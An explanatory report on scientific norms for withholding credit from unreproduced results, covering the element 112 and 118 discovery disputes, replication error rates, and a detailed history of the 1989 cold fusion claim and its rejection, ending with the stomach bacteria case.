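# Withholding credit from unreproduced results: scientific norms from cold fusion to data-sharing rules, and AI debate

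## What it means to withhold credit until a result is reproduced

In many sciences, a new result does not count as established when it is first announced. Other researchers may first have to reproduce it or rerun the analysis behind it, and in some fields a journal must have approved the study plan before anyone knew the outcome. Until these conditions are met, colleagues withhold some of the acceptance the result would otherwise earn. These norms are shared expectations that journals and learned societies sometimes turn into written rules. They differ in what they require and in how well they separate sound work from flawed work. They also bear on AI debate, a newer proposal for how people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides, sometimes on an argument that nobody can independently rerun.

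Credit for discovering element 112 took thirteen years under such a rule. In 1996 a team under Sigurd Hofmann at GSI, a heavy-ion laboratory in Darmstadt, Germany, fired zinc ions at a lead target and reported two atoms of a new element. Such atoms last a fraction of a second, so the team had to identify them from their decay. The nucleus emits an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons), the lighter nucleus that remains emits another, and so on down a chain. Each step has its own energy and typical delay. If the chain reaches nuclei that physicists already know, and the energies and delays there match the known values, researchers can count back to the original element.

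A joint working party of the international unions of chemistry and physics (IUPAC and IUPAP) decides who discovered a new element. In *On the discovery of the elements 110–112*, Karol, Nakahara and colleagues (2001) praised the quality of GSI's data for a new element but declined to credit the discovery. The two decay chains agreed at only one step, which involved a nucleus nobody had characterised before. "Confirmation by further results is needed", they wrote, adding that they did not mean to declare the result invalid.

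Their caution turned out to have some basis. When the GSI team went back to its 1996 data, it could not find one of the two chains and withdrew it. A new run had meanwhile produced another chain, but Karol, Nakahara and colleagues (2003), in *On the claims for discovery of elements 110, 111, 112, 114, 116*, again declined to accept the claim. Then a group at RIKEN in Japan ran the same zinc-on-lead reaction, with very little background noise, and recorded two chains that matched GSI's. Barber, Gäggeler and colleagues (2009), in *Discovery of the element with atomic number 112*, accepted the GSI work as the first evidence of the element and cited the RIKEN measurements as support.

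By contrast, a 1999 claim to have made element 118 could not be reproduced. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had reported three decay chains, but its later runs produced no more, and according to Physics Today's *Element 118 Bows Out* (2001), searches in Germany, Japan and France also found nothing. The team retracted the paper, as Berkeley Lab's *Results of Element 118 Experiment Retracted* (2001) records, and investigators concluded that the evidence was fabricated. *Controversy-plagued superheavy element 118 finally created* (2006) describes how a Russian–American collaboration made the element by a different reaction. The Berkeley team lost credit for its own evidence, but a statement can still prove true after the evidence first offered for it has failed.

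### Credit and the burden of proof

When other scientists accept a claim, it earns credit in the form of publication, citation, funding, and use as a premise in later work. The American sociologist Robert Merton held in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that a scientist's only property in a discovery is "recognition and esteem". For a new element, that recognition includes the right to propose a name. *Name and symbol of the element with atomic number 112* (2010) records that the GSI team's proposal, copernicium, became official in 2010. Scientists can grant one part of credit while withholding another. The GSI team published its claim in 1996, and other laboratories worked from it for years before the team gained the right to propose a name.

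Whether later work can use a result as a premise probably matters most, as claims to have discovered new elements show. Researchers identify a new nucleus by tracing its decay into nuclei that earlier teams have identified, so one false identification would give later teams a wrong value to match against.

The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can confirm or refute a claim. For new elements, the burden is on the claimant. The working party's criteria call for a demonstration "beyond reasonable doubt". Their drafters would have liked to require a repeat, "preferably in another laboratory and preferably by a different technique", but left room to waive it. Most journals publish a paper once it satisfies its reviewers, without anyone having repeated the work, and a reader who doubts the result has to show that it is wrong.

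### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Suppose an economist reports, from a survey of 2,000 people, that a training course raised wages by 8%.

- Reproducibility means getting the same result by running the same analysis on the same data. A colleague runs the economist's code on the survey file and gets 8%.
- Robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with a different, defensible analysis. The colleague treats missing answers in another reasonable way and gets 7%.
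- Replicability means getting a consistent result when the same question is tested on independent data. Another team surveys new people who took the course and finds a similar rise.

In this report, the original study is the one that first made a claim, and a replication is a later study that tests the claim on independent data. A rerun is any independent repetition of the work behind a claim, whether an experiment, an analysis or a proof. Scientists use these words loosely, and what the element criteria call reproducibility is called replicability here.

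A claim can do well on one of these and badly on another. Part of GSI's 1996 evidence failed a reproducibility check because the team could not recover one chain from its own data, but the claim replicated in Japan. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale when a programme named SCORE tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences in all three ways. According to a summary by the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, about half of the claims reproduced precisely and roughly three quarters at least approximately. Only about a third of re-analyses came within a narrow tolerance of the original effect, though most led to the same qualitative conclusion. About half of the claims replicated. Success on one measure was only modestly correlated with success on the others.

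### Rejecting, suspending judgement, crediting provisionally

A scientist who meets an unreproduced claim can reject it, suspend judgement or credit it provisionally. Rejecting it means treating it as false and stopping work on it. Suspending judgement means neither relying on it nor denying it until more evidence arrives. Crediting it provisionally means publishing it, citing it and building on it, but withdrawing the credit if a rerun fails.

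| Response | Cost if the claim is true | Cost if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Science may lose the result for a long time, because few people test what they believe to be false | Almost none |
| Suspend judgement | Delay, both for the discoverers and for anyone who would have built on the result | The time and money that go into reruns |
| Credit provisionally | Almost none, unless a faulty rerun leads people to withdraw the credit | Others build on the error until someone finds it, and some go on doing so afterwards |

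The 2003 report on the element claims includes suspended judgement, provisional credit and something close to rejection. Karol and colleagues suspended judgement on elements 112, 114 and 116. Element 110 had been credited in 2001, but by 2003 the GSI team had found that it could not reconstruct one of the four original chains. The working party looked again, found the remaining chains persuasive and let the credit stand, which is how provisional credit is supposed to work. It was hardest on Amnon Marinov's collaboration, which had argued since 1971 that protons striking tungsten produce element 112. That interpretation needed effects several orders of magnitude beyond anything known, and other groups had tried and failed to find comparable yields. The working party was "unconvinced", which formally only refuses credit but is about as near to rejection as it came.

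Suspending judgement differs from rejecting a result mostly in what people do next. The working party encouraged the laboratories to continue, and RIKEN used beam time on element 112. After cold fusion was announced in 1989, by contrast, most physicists went from suspending judgement to rejecting the claim within months, and few continued testing it.

Suspending judgement on element 112 delayed its recognition, and some of the grounds for doubt were mistaken. In 2001 the working party doubted the surviving 1996 decay chain partly because it included an alpha energy for rutherfordium-261 that disagreed with the published values. Later experiments supported the existence of a second, short-lived state of that nucleus that emits alpha particles at that energy.

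### A filter with two error rates

Each of these norms filters the claims that receive credit. It can err by accepting a false claim (a false positive) or by refusing a true one (a false negative). A journal could avoid all false negatives by printing everything, or all false positives by printing nothing, so judging a norm requires knowing both error rates.

How often a replication requirement denies credit to true claims depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 claims are true, each replication has 90% power, and a false claim has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If credit requires one successful replication, 54 of the true claims and 2 false ones receive it. If it requires two in a row, about 49 true claims (0.9 × 0.9 × 60) and almost no false ones do. The stricter rule rejects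 two more false claims but also five more true ones. Whether it is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the answer for a drug will differ from the answer for a theory of cosmology. With power of only 50%, even the single-replication rule would deny credit to 30 of the 60 true claims.

The phrase "of a stated size" matters because a replication can miss a real effect that is smaller than originally reported. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the SCORE paper on replication by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, reports tests of 274 claims from 54 journals, of which 151 (55.1%) produced a statistically significant result in the original pattern. Median power was 99.6% for detecting effects as large as the original studies had reported, but the replications found effects less than half that size at the median. On a standard approximation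 (a two-sided test at the 5% level), a study with 99.6% power for some effect has only about 64% power for an effect half as large. Some of the failures could therefore be real effects that the original studies had exaggerated. Refusing credit to such a claim is correct if it was about the size of the effect, but a mistake if it was only that an effect exists.

The error rates also depend on what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues judged replications in thirteen ways, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

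One cannot infer a filter's error rate from the share of claims it stops. For example, *Organic Syntheses*, a chemistry journal published since 1921, accepts an article only after an editor's laboratory has successfully repeated each reaction at least twice, according to the ACS Division of Organic Chemistry. *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* reports that the journal rejected 7.5% of submissions between 2010 and 2016 because the editors could not come reasonably close to the reported yield or selectivity. Some of those procedures were presumably unreliable, but others may have worked well for the chemists who devised them, even though the editors consult the authors when a check runs into trouble. Dividing the 7.5% into correct refusals and false negatives would require some other way of learning which procedures worked.

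The philosopher John Norton (2015), in *Replicability of Experiment*, goes further and denies that any universal principle links replication to truth. He argues that a credible result may survive a failed replication, and a successful replication may fail to vindicate an incredible result, depending on the background facts of the case. Barber and colleagues had a similar worry that exact copies of an experiment "could easily camouflage systematic error", because two laboratories with the same flawed method can agree and both be wrong. If Norton is right, a norm's error rates depend on the field and period. The norm can still be treated as a filter, but an error rate from psychology does not automatically hold in nuclear physics.

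### Where each norm acts

The norms catch different errors partly because they act at different stages of research and publication. Registered reports come earliest. A journal reviews the question and method and provisionally accepts the paper before the results are known, so neither researchers nor editors can choose what to publish based on how attractive the results are. Data and code rules apply at publication, when authors must share the materials others need to check reproducibility and robustness. These rules do little to catch bad data, because rerunning the code on invented numbers can still reproduce the published result. Replication usually comes last, often years later, and costs the most, but it is the only one of these checks that brings in new data. *Organic Syntheses* is an exception because it requires replication before publication, which is feasible when a repeat takes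 a chemist and a fume hood but much less so when it takes an accelerator.

### Boyle, Popper and Merton

The demand that more than one person vouch for an experiment goes back at least to the 1660s and Robert Boyle's air pump, which used a hand-worked piston to draw the air out of a glass vessel. Steven Shapin's *Pump and Circumstance* (1984) and his later book with Simon Schaffer, *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, reconstruct how Boyle got what happened in the vessel accepted as fact. One man's observation was not enough, according to the book's chapter "Seeing and Believing". Boyle compared the need for several witnesses to a murder trial, in which one witness could not convict but two ordinarily could, because the agreement of testimonies that are each merely probable may amount to "a moral certainty".

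Boyle multiplied his witnesses. The Royal Society, London's new scientific society, had the pump worked in its public rooms, and Robert Hooke, who had largely built it, drew up a procedure under which those present would sign a register. Boyle named distinguished observers in print. He also described his apparatus in enough detail for readers to repeat the trials, but few could, because the pumps were expensive and unreliable. Shapin could trace only a handful in the whole decade, and after five or six years Boyle had heard "but of one or two engines" in working order elsewhere. Most readers had to settle for what Shapin calls virtual witnessing, in which a report was detailed enough for them to picture the scene. Both kinds of witnessing give some protection against a liar or a careless observer, but much less against a leaking pump, because everyone in the room sees the effect of the same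 leak.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the demand for reproducible results a logical basis in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He argued that a scientific statement must be open to testing by anyone, and that an unrepeatable event has no significance for science because nobody can test it. He applied the same standard to refutations. Scientists should count a theory as falsified only when they have a reproducible effect that conflicts with it, not just a stray observation. It seems to follow that a single failed replication needs repeating as well.

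Merton described the demand as a social norm that scientists enforce on each other whatever their private motives. He called it organised scepticism, and it includes a "temporary suspension of judgment" while colleagues examine a claim by empirical and logical standards. He also credited the "rigorous policing" of scientists by fellow experts with what he took to be the near absence of fraud in science, but he offered no counts. The element 118 affair fits his account only in part. Someone fabricated evidence even though rivals were certain to try the experiment, but the rivals did expose the claim within about two years. They had the accelerators and a strong reason to use them, whereas most of Boyle's readers had no air pump.

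## The 1989 cold fusion claim and how it was rejected

On 23 March 1989, electrochemists Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton in England announced at a press conference in Salt Lake City that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass jar at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases millions of times more energy per reaction than a chemical reaction does. It normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees because nuclei repel each other so strongly. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* (1989), physicists had by then spent thirty years and perhaps $10 billion on controlled fusion without getting useful energy from it.

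Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and most of them failed. Those failures contributed to the claim's quick rejection, as did errors in the heat measurements and a conflict with nuclear physics, though the rejection is usually attributed to the failures alone.

### Excess heat as a small difference

The cell held a palladium rod surrounded by platinum wire, immersed in heavy water, which is water made with deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. A dissolved lithium compound made the liquid conductive. A current split the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbled off at the platinum, and deuterium, much of which soaked into the palladium. Fleischmann and Pons hoped the metal would pack deuterium nuclei closely enough for some to fuse.

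Fleischmann and Pons's main evidence was excess heat, which they calculated by subtracting the heat they expected from the heat they measured. Suppose a cell draws 1 ampere at 5 volts, so it takes in 5 watts of electrical power. Part of that power splits the heavy water, and if the gases escape, they carry away 1.53 watts per ampere. The other 3.47 watts should appear as heat. If the experimenter measures 4 watts of heat, the excess is 0.53 watts. That is 11% of the input power or 15% of the expected heat, and researchers quoted excesses both ways.

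Fleischmann and Pons reported excess heat of 5% to 111% in nine cells. They also reported that some palladium gave off more than 4 million joules per cubic centimetre during runs of over 120 hours. By a rough calculation, burning all the deuterium that a cubic centimetre of palladium can hold would release less than 20,000 joules, so they looked for a nuclear source. But in June, Physics Today (1989) pointed out that heat alone could not prove fusion.

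The US Department of Energy asked its Energy Research Advisory Board to assess the claims, and a panel of scientists spent about six months on them. The board's report, *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), describes several ways in which a cell could seem to produce excess heat. One is recombination, in which deuterium and oxygen react on bare palladium or platinum above the liquid, turning back into heavy water and releasing heat. In the example above, recombination of a third of the gas would supply 0.51 watts, almost all of the excess. Only two of the nine cells in the original paper showed more excess heat than complete recombination could have supplied, and then only slightly more. Many groups measured the escaping gas to guard against this error, but others did not, or measured it too roughly. A closed cell, in which a catalyst recombines all the gas, avoids the problem, and researchers had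 very rarely reported excess heat from one.

Calibration was a subtler problem. Experimenters put the cell in a water bath, measured how much warmer it was than the bath, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient, the watts lost per degree. To find the coefficient, they switched on a small heater of known power inside the running cell and recorded the extra rise in temperature. But heat loss grows faster than the temperature difference, so a test based on the extra rise gives a higher coefficient than the average over the whole difference. Suppose a cell gives off 4 watts at 10 degrees above the bath, an average of 0.40 watts per degree, and the heater test yields 0.42. The experimenter then calculates 4.2 watts and reports 0.2 watts of excess heat that does not exist. The panel judged that a calibration error of a few percent would invalidate nearly all the positive reports, and its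 members saw no laboratory that had calibrated thoroughly enough to rule one out.

Poor stirring was another possible source of error. If the liquid near the thermometer is warmer than the rest, the cell appears to give off more heat than it does, and critics suspected that the gas bubbles did not mix the liquid well enough. Fleischmann and Pons answered that the temperature in their cells was uniform to about a hundredth of a degree. In *Calorimetry of the palladium-deuterium-heavy water system* (1990), Fleischmann, Pons and colleagues also defended the accuracy of these simple cells by fitting a mathematical model of the calorimeter to their data. The stirring objection is probably weaker than the ones about recombination and calibration, since R. H. Wilson, who otherwise criticised their calorimetry, agreed that the cells did not need a mechanical stirrer.

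These errors mattered because the signals were small. Several groups' excess heat corresponded to about half a degree, which a typical thermocouple registers as 20 millionths of a volt, and the scatter in the readings was a third to a half of that. Even believers agreed that the effect appeared in only some cells, yet the panel found no group with positive results that had run as many control cells (with ordinary water, or with platinum in place of palladium) as test cells. Every positive report that panel members could study in detail had problems of this kind.

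### The missing neutrons

Fusion leaves products that are far easier to detect than a small amount of heat. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always do one of two things, about equally often. They make helium-3 and a neutron, releasing 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV), or they make tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and a proton, releasing 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or about 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt of fusion needs

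1 ÷ (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second.

Half of the fusion reactions emit a neutron, producing about 850 billion neutrons a second. Norton quotes a contemporary account in which the fusion researcher Robert McCrory pointed out that this much radiation would have killed everyone in the room.

Fleischmann and Pons did claim to have detected neutrons, but a billion times too few to explain their heat, which would be under a thousand a second for each watt. They had inferred the neutrons from gamma rays, which hydrogen in the surrounding water emits at 2.2 MeV when it captures a neutron. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed that the published gamma-ray peak was narrower than that type of detector could produce and that the energy scale was inconsistent. After the two groups debated this in the journals, the Energy Research Advisory Board's panel concluded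 that the peak was an artefact of the apparatus.

Fleischmann and Pons had argued from the start that most of the energy came from an unknown nuclear process. One possibility was that all the fusions inside palladium take the tritium route, which emits no neutrons. But the fast tritium nuclei would then strike other deuterium and release about 100 million neutrons a second per watt. Another possibility was that the deuterium fuses into ordinary helium-4, which normally happens about ten million times less often than the other two reactions. That reaction emits a very energetic gamma ray, which nobody saw. Some proposed that the metal absorbs this energy as vibration. The panel replied that any such transfer would have to work through electromagnetic forces and would emit detectable radiation.

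Michael Salamon and colleagues, also at the University of Utah, took detectors into Pons's laboratory. Over 67 hours with several cells running, they found no neutrons above background and set an upper limit of one neutron per second from any cell. They also monitored for gamma rays for 831.5 hours and found none that indicated fusion. The excess heat came and went, so the cells may not have been producing any at the time. But a cell producing even a thousandth of a watt by ordinary fusion would have emitted several hundred million times the neutron limit.

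### From the press conference to the panel

Fleischmann and Pons submitted a manuscript to a specialist journal on 11 March, but the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal reported their claim before other scientists had the paper. They also sent a version to *Nature*, but withdrew it when the editor asked for more details, saying they were too busy. Physics Today describes researchers estimating the size of the cell from newspaper photographs, and a team at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) guessing wrongly at what was dissolved in the heavy water. Some of the early failures to reproduce the result therefore came from experiments that differed from the original.

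Many early reports of success did not last. On 11 April, the day after the original paper appeared, Charles Martin's group at Texas A&M University announced excess energy of 20% to 80%. The group retracted the result on 19 June, while panel members were visiting. *Whatever happened to cold fusion?* (Voss, 1999) describes chemists attempting nuclear physics, physicists attempting electrochemistry, and laboratories that announced confirmations before running adequate controls and then had to withdraw them.

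Neutron reports followed a similar course, because humidity or vibration could make the counters register neutrons that weren't there. In documents that the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989) collected in June, Sandia National Laboratories reported running Utah-type cells for up to 45 days without heat, tritium or neutrons. It also reported false neutron signals from its equipment, some of them in bursts. An Italian group at Frascati had reported neutrons in April from titanium cooled in deuterium gas, but later told the panel that it had not confirmed them.

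One of these reruns included some of the claimants. Steven Jones of Brigham Young University had claimed in 1989 to see neutrons, though no excess heat, from a cell much like the Utah one. Physicists at Los Alamos had seen bursts of up to 100 neutrons in about 30% of samples that they cooled and then warmed. Researchers from Yale, Brookhaven National Laboratory and Brigham Young then copied the Los Alamos conditions with a detector of similar efficiency, adding counters to flag showers of cosmic rays, particles from space that also produce neutrons. In 103 hours the joint team saw no burst larger than five neutrons, and every burst of five coincided with a cosmic-ray event.

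Pons and Fleischmann appeared before a committee of the House of Representatives on 26 April, and the University of Utah's president suggested that Congress provide $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million cold fusion institute.

The negative tests at Caltech, MIT and Harwell, Britain's nuclear research laboratory, carried particular weight. All three used open cells, as the original experiment did, and one or more forms of palladium. The details below come from the panel's summary.

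| Laboratory | How it measured heat | Cells or running time | Current (milliamperes per cm²) | Controls | Found none of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Heater adjusted to hold the cell at a fixed temperature; also direct heat-flow sensors | 5 cells | 72–140 | Ordinary water | Excess heat, neutrons, tritium, helium |
| MIT | Heater adjusted to hold the cell at a fixed temperature | Over 200 hours | 69 | Ordinary water | Excess heat, neutrons, tritium |
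| Harwell | The Utah method, and heat-flow sensors | 11 cells, up to 33 days | 20–530 | 14 cells with ordinary water or platinum | Excess heat, neutrons, tritium, gamma rays |

The fixed-temperature method used at Caltech and MIT reduces the calibration problem, because the cell stays at one temperature and the experimenter measures the heat it produces by how far the heater can be turned down. Harwell ran more controls than test cells. The Caltech paper, *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989), also reports trying several metallurgical treatments and electrolytes, a reasonable precaution when nobody knew which ones mattered. The panel used the Caltech data to calculate an upper limit on the energetic gamma rays that accompany helium-4. The limit is roughly one gamma ray per second for a cubic centimetre of loaded palladium, whereas generating a watt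 from that reaction would produce about 260 billion per second.

Nathan Lewis's Caltech group presented its null results on 1 May at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore. Within a week Harwell announced a null result too, and the Sunday Times story *Harwell scientists pour cold water on cold fusion* (1989) treated it as decisive. But on 9 May several papers at the Electrochemical Society in Los Angeles reported excess heat, including a burst that had supposedly released 50 times the electrical energy put in. Researchers presented both positive and null results at a workshop in Santa Fe later that month.

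### Five groups against thirteen

The Energy Research Advisory Board approved the panel's report in November 1989. Its table of published and submitted heat measurements lists five groups that found excess heat (two at Texas A&M and one each at Utah, Stanford and Minnesota) and thirteen that did not. A second table, of unpublished and private reports, lists eleven groups with excess heat or bursts in some cells and thirteen with none. The panel noted that when groups with positive results supplied complete cells or materials to other laboratories, the recipients mostly saw no excess heat. Panel members visited several laboratories and never saw a cell that its owners claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

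The panel found the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive" and recommended against any special funding or research centre. But it was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments within existing programmes, and it asked for closed cells, exchanged materials, and searches for heat and fusion products in the same cell. Norman Ramsey, the Harvard physicist who co-chaired the panel, pressed for a preamble conceding that it could not say categorically that every claim had been proved or disproved. A good experiment that found nothing could always be dismissed as having failed to work "for unknown reasons", a problem related to what sociologists call the experimenter's regress. Ramsey told Physics Today that the panel had chosen the word "persuasive" deliberately and did not mean that the claim was untrue. Ten years later Voss wrote that the panel had concluded there was nothing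 to cold fusion, which is a firmer conclusion than the panel's own.

Norton, who holds that the value of any replication depends on background facts, doubts that the failed replications were the main reason cold fusion was rejected. He argues that five successes against thirteen failures favours the sceptics but is hardly enough to dismiss an effect that would be so useful if it were real. In his reading, the panel relied more on the missing fusion products and on nuclear theory. Believers and sceptics drew opposite conclusions from the same experiments because they disagreed about whether that theory held inside palladium.

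Several facts support him. The unpublished reports, which he does not count, were split almost evenly. The panel's theoretical case was also very strong. Deuterium nuclei sit about 0.17 nanometres apart in palladium, more than twice as far as in a molecule of deuterium gas. In the gas, the calculated rate is one fusion a year in a mass of deuterium equal to the sun's. The reported effects would require a rate 40 to 50 powers of ten higher. Some panel members also seem to have made up their minds early. New Energy Times, a website that favours the claim but hosts many of the panel's papers, quotes Richard Garwin and John Schiffer responding to a list of eight positive results. Garwin wrote "I just don't believe it", and Schiffer was inclined to ignore the data.

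But Norton makes too little of the heat measurements. He correctly notes that the panel's introduction gives them only a few sentences, but the panel also devoted a chapter and a six-page appendix to them. The problems it found there would have undermined the positive reports even for someone who knew no nuclear physics, and they matter more than the number of groups on each side. The neutron argument was also partly experimental. Physicists had used accelerators to measure the near-equal split between the neutron and tritium reactions, and Fleischmann and Pons had offered neutrons as evidence. When others looked for those neutrons and found none, they failed to replicate part of the original claim.

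Scientists probably went from doubting cold fusion to rejecting it mainly because it conflicted with nuclear theory. Without that conflict, a few erratic positive results with doubtful calibration would have left the excess heat unconfirmed, much as element 112 was in 2001, and more laboratories might have kept looking for a cause. Nuclear physics allowed for element 112 but gave strong reasons to expect no fusion in palladium. Theory could rule out any known kind of deuterium fusion as the source of the heat, but it could not show that the heat measurements were wrong.

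The panel's membership also gave critics grounds to complain that the claim's opponents had judged it. The panel included Mark Wrighton, the chemist who led MIT's negative heat experiment, but nobody named in the five positive groups. This does not make the panel's analysis wrong, and anyone could check its points about calibration and recombination.

### The proponents' case

The chemist Edmund Storms, who took up cold fusion while working at Los Alamos (Storms 2004), accepts replication as the test and argues that cold fusion passed it. Norton quotes his 2007 book, in which Storms says that laboratories have duplicated the basic claims hundreds of times. Its table of experiments reporting anomalous power fills nearly ten pages. Storms concedes that nobody knows the conditions the effect requires and that it appears only when a lucky combination occurs. He accuses the sceptics of letting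 theory overrule observation. Norton replies on their behalf that established theory rests on a much larger body of experiments, so they too are following observation.

A list of successes is also weak evidence without the number of attempts. If the calibration error described earlier affected many cells, one would expect enough trials to produce hundreds of positive results, and these would come from different laboratories because the laboratories shared the method. Storms (2000) also explains the missing radiation by arguing that it is generally weak and mostly absorbed before it reaches a detector, but this is hard to reconcile with neutrons, which at these energies pass through the walls of a large vessel.

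Defenders also argued that the negative experiments had never reached the right conditions. In 1991 Michael McKubre, an electrochemist at SRI International in California, suggested that palladium must hold more than 0.9 deuterium atoms per palladium atom before any heat appears. The Caltech cells had reached only about 0.77 to 0.80. Others proposed a minimum current of roughly 100 milliamperes per square centimetre, which would exclude MIT's test. If such thresholds exist, failures below them do not count against the effect. This is a fair point, but the thresholds do not fit the early record very well. Fleischmann and Pons had reported excess heat at 8 and 64 milliamperes per square centimetre, and Harwell and Bell Laboratories found none at more than 500. Sandia used other methods to load palladium to ratios of 0.9 and 1.6 and saw no charged particles from fusion, though that work did not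 test for heat.

Some critics reanalysed the negative experiments. Steven Krivit's *Analysis of 1989 Experiments That Allegedly Disproved "Cold Fusion"* lists several teams that claimed to find serious errors, or signs of overlooked excess power, in the Caltech, MIT and Harwell data. Krivit is a partisan source, and some of the reanalysts were also advocates. Still, negative experiments deserve the same scrutiny as positive ones, and if the Caltech or MIT heat measurements were less precise than the experimenters believed, they are weaker evidence against a small excess. That would not make them evidence of fusion, and it would not affect the neutron and gamma-ray results.

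The proponents' best evidence may be the work of Melvin Miles, a chemist at the Naval Weapons Center in China Lake, California. The panel had counted his group among the thirteen that found no excess heat. By late 1989 he was reporting excess heat, and in 1991 he announced that it correlated with helium in the gases from his cells. By his count, heat and helium were either both present or both absent in 30 of 33 experiments. He measured between 10¹¹ and 10¹² helium atoms per second per watt, roughly what fusion into helium-4 would produce.

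A correlation of that kind would meet the panel's demand for heat and a fusion product from the same cell. But air contains helium, which researchers had mistaken for a fusion product before. In the 1920s the German chemists Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters announced that palladium turned hydrogen into helium, then acknowledged that the helium had come from the air. Voss describes a cell from the late 1990s whose inventor, Les Case, said it made helium. Lynn Marshall examined it at Oak Ridge and found only background levels, along with enough air in the sample to indicate a leak. Leaks could explain Miles's pattern only if they happened to track heat, so they are not a complete answer. But helium-4 without its gamma ray would still require a new nuclear process, and a few hundred billion atoms a second is very little to collect without contamination.

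### Reruns since 1989

The claim's supporters had the time and money to make more careful attempts. The University of Utah's institute closed in 1991 after failing to replicate the earlier results, according to Voss. Pons and Fleischmann moved to a laboratory in France funded by Technova, a Toyota subsidiary. The laboratory spent about £12 million before it closed in 1998. Japan's government had ended its support in 1997. These attempts are stronger evidence than the hurried ones in the spring of 1989, because the people running them had every reason to find the right conditions.

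The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) records that a group of researchers asked the department in late 2003 to review cold fusion again. Eighteen scientists reviewed the group's 30-page paper, and nine of them also heard presentations from six research groups. Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005) reports that the reviewers split over whether the evidence for excess power was compelling. Most of them, including some who accepted the excess power, said that the effects were not repeatable, had not grown in more than a decade, and in many cases were poorly documented. The department again declined to set aside funding and again said it would consider individual proposals. McKubre took some comfort from being "treated like normal scientists".

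Google later funded a larger attempt to reproduce the effect, reasoning that the original rejection might have been premature. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), by researchers from several institutions, reported no evidence of the effect. All 420 tests for excess heat were negative. Believers can still say that none of the tests hit the right combination of conditions, but that reply has less force after thirty years in which nobody has specified a combination that lets an outsider produce the heat.

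In 2025 a group at the University of British Columbia reported in *Nature* that loading palladium with deuterium in an electrochemical cell raised the rate of fusion by about 15%, but this does not vindicate the 1989 claim. The fusion came from deuterium ions that the apparatus accelerated into the metal, and physicists have known for decades that fast deuterium ions fuse when they hit a target containing deuterium. The electrochemical cell increased the amount of deuterium in the metal for the ions to hit. The researchers detected the fusion by its neutrons, which were missing in 1989. Most accelerated ions slow down in the metal before they can fuse, so the process uses far more power than it releases. The experiment also sped up a reaction that already occurs by only 15%, while the 1989 claim required an increase of 40 or more powers of ten.

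## When independent confirmation is demanded and when it is waived

Norton's doubts about the cold fusion reruns are part of a wider argument in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), a book on how evidence supports conclusions. He holds that background facts determine how much a replication counts as evidence. This would explain why scientists have disbelieved results that others repeated but credited a single event that nobody could repeat, which otherwise looks inconsistent.

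### What a repeat can rule out

Norton divides background knowledge into experimental conditions and confounding conditions. Experimental conditions are those under which the effect, if it is real, will show up in the result. Confounding conditions can produce the same result without the effect, or hide the effect when it is there. In a drug trial, the experimental conditions include the fact that only one group takes the drug and the rarely stated assumption that the drug could have an effect. Random assignment and blinding guard against confounding conditions, such as one group being healthier to begin with.

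Repeating an experiment tests only for the confounding conditions that the repeat changes. If a second technician gets the same result, the first technician's habits were not the whole cause. Getting the same result with new samples rules out a contaminated batch, and getting it in a new laboratory rules out a fault in the old one. If the same people repeat the work with the same equipment, they rule out little except a chance error. Repetition alone also cannot show that the experiment is a suitable test of the effect. For example, two laboratories can agree that a cell gives off heat without learning whether fusion is the source.

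A demand for independent confirmation is vague until someone says who should repeat the work and what they should change. The working party on new elements preferred confirmation from another laboratory using another technique, which is about the strictest form of the demand. Norton uses four cases to show how scientists respond to repeat experiments.

| | Scientists followed the repeat | Scientists discounted the repeat |
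|---|---|---|
| The repeat agreed | Stomach bacteria and ulcers: claim accepted | Trials of prayer for the sick: claim still disbelieved |
| The repeat disagreed | Cold fusion: claim rejected | Miller's ether-drift experiment: relativity kept |

### Stomach bacteria

In June 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria on a sample of inflamed stomach lining. Doctors had learned as students that bacteria do not grow in the stomach. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) recalls clinicians asking why nobody had described these bacteria before. People had described them many times over a century, mostly in animals, and had regarded them as unimportant oddities. Older human specimens were also poor, because the bacteria disappeared while the preservative slowly soaked in from the outside.

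In 1982 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, a trainee gastroenterologist, took samples from 100 consecutive patients. Every patient with a duodenal ulcer carried a bacterium later named *Helicobacter pylori*. At first they could not grow it, because technicians threw out culture plates that looked empty after 48 hours, but it grew on plates that happened to be left for five days over Easter. Another laboratory following the normal routine would probably have failed to grow it too.

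Warren and Marshall sent their main paper to the *Lancet* in January 1984. According to Warren, the editors wanted to publish it but could not find a reviewer who believed the findings. Martin Skirrow, who had chaired a conference where Marshall presented the work, had the work repeated in his own laboratory with similar results and told the journal, which then published the paper unaltered. An article in the Medical Journal of Australia, *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, gives a slightly milder account, in which the reviewers would not agree that the paper was important. It dates publication to June 1984, so the demand for a repeat delayed the paper by at most five months.

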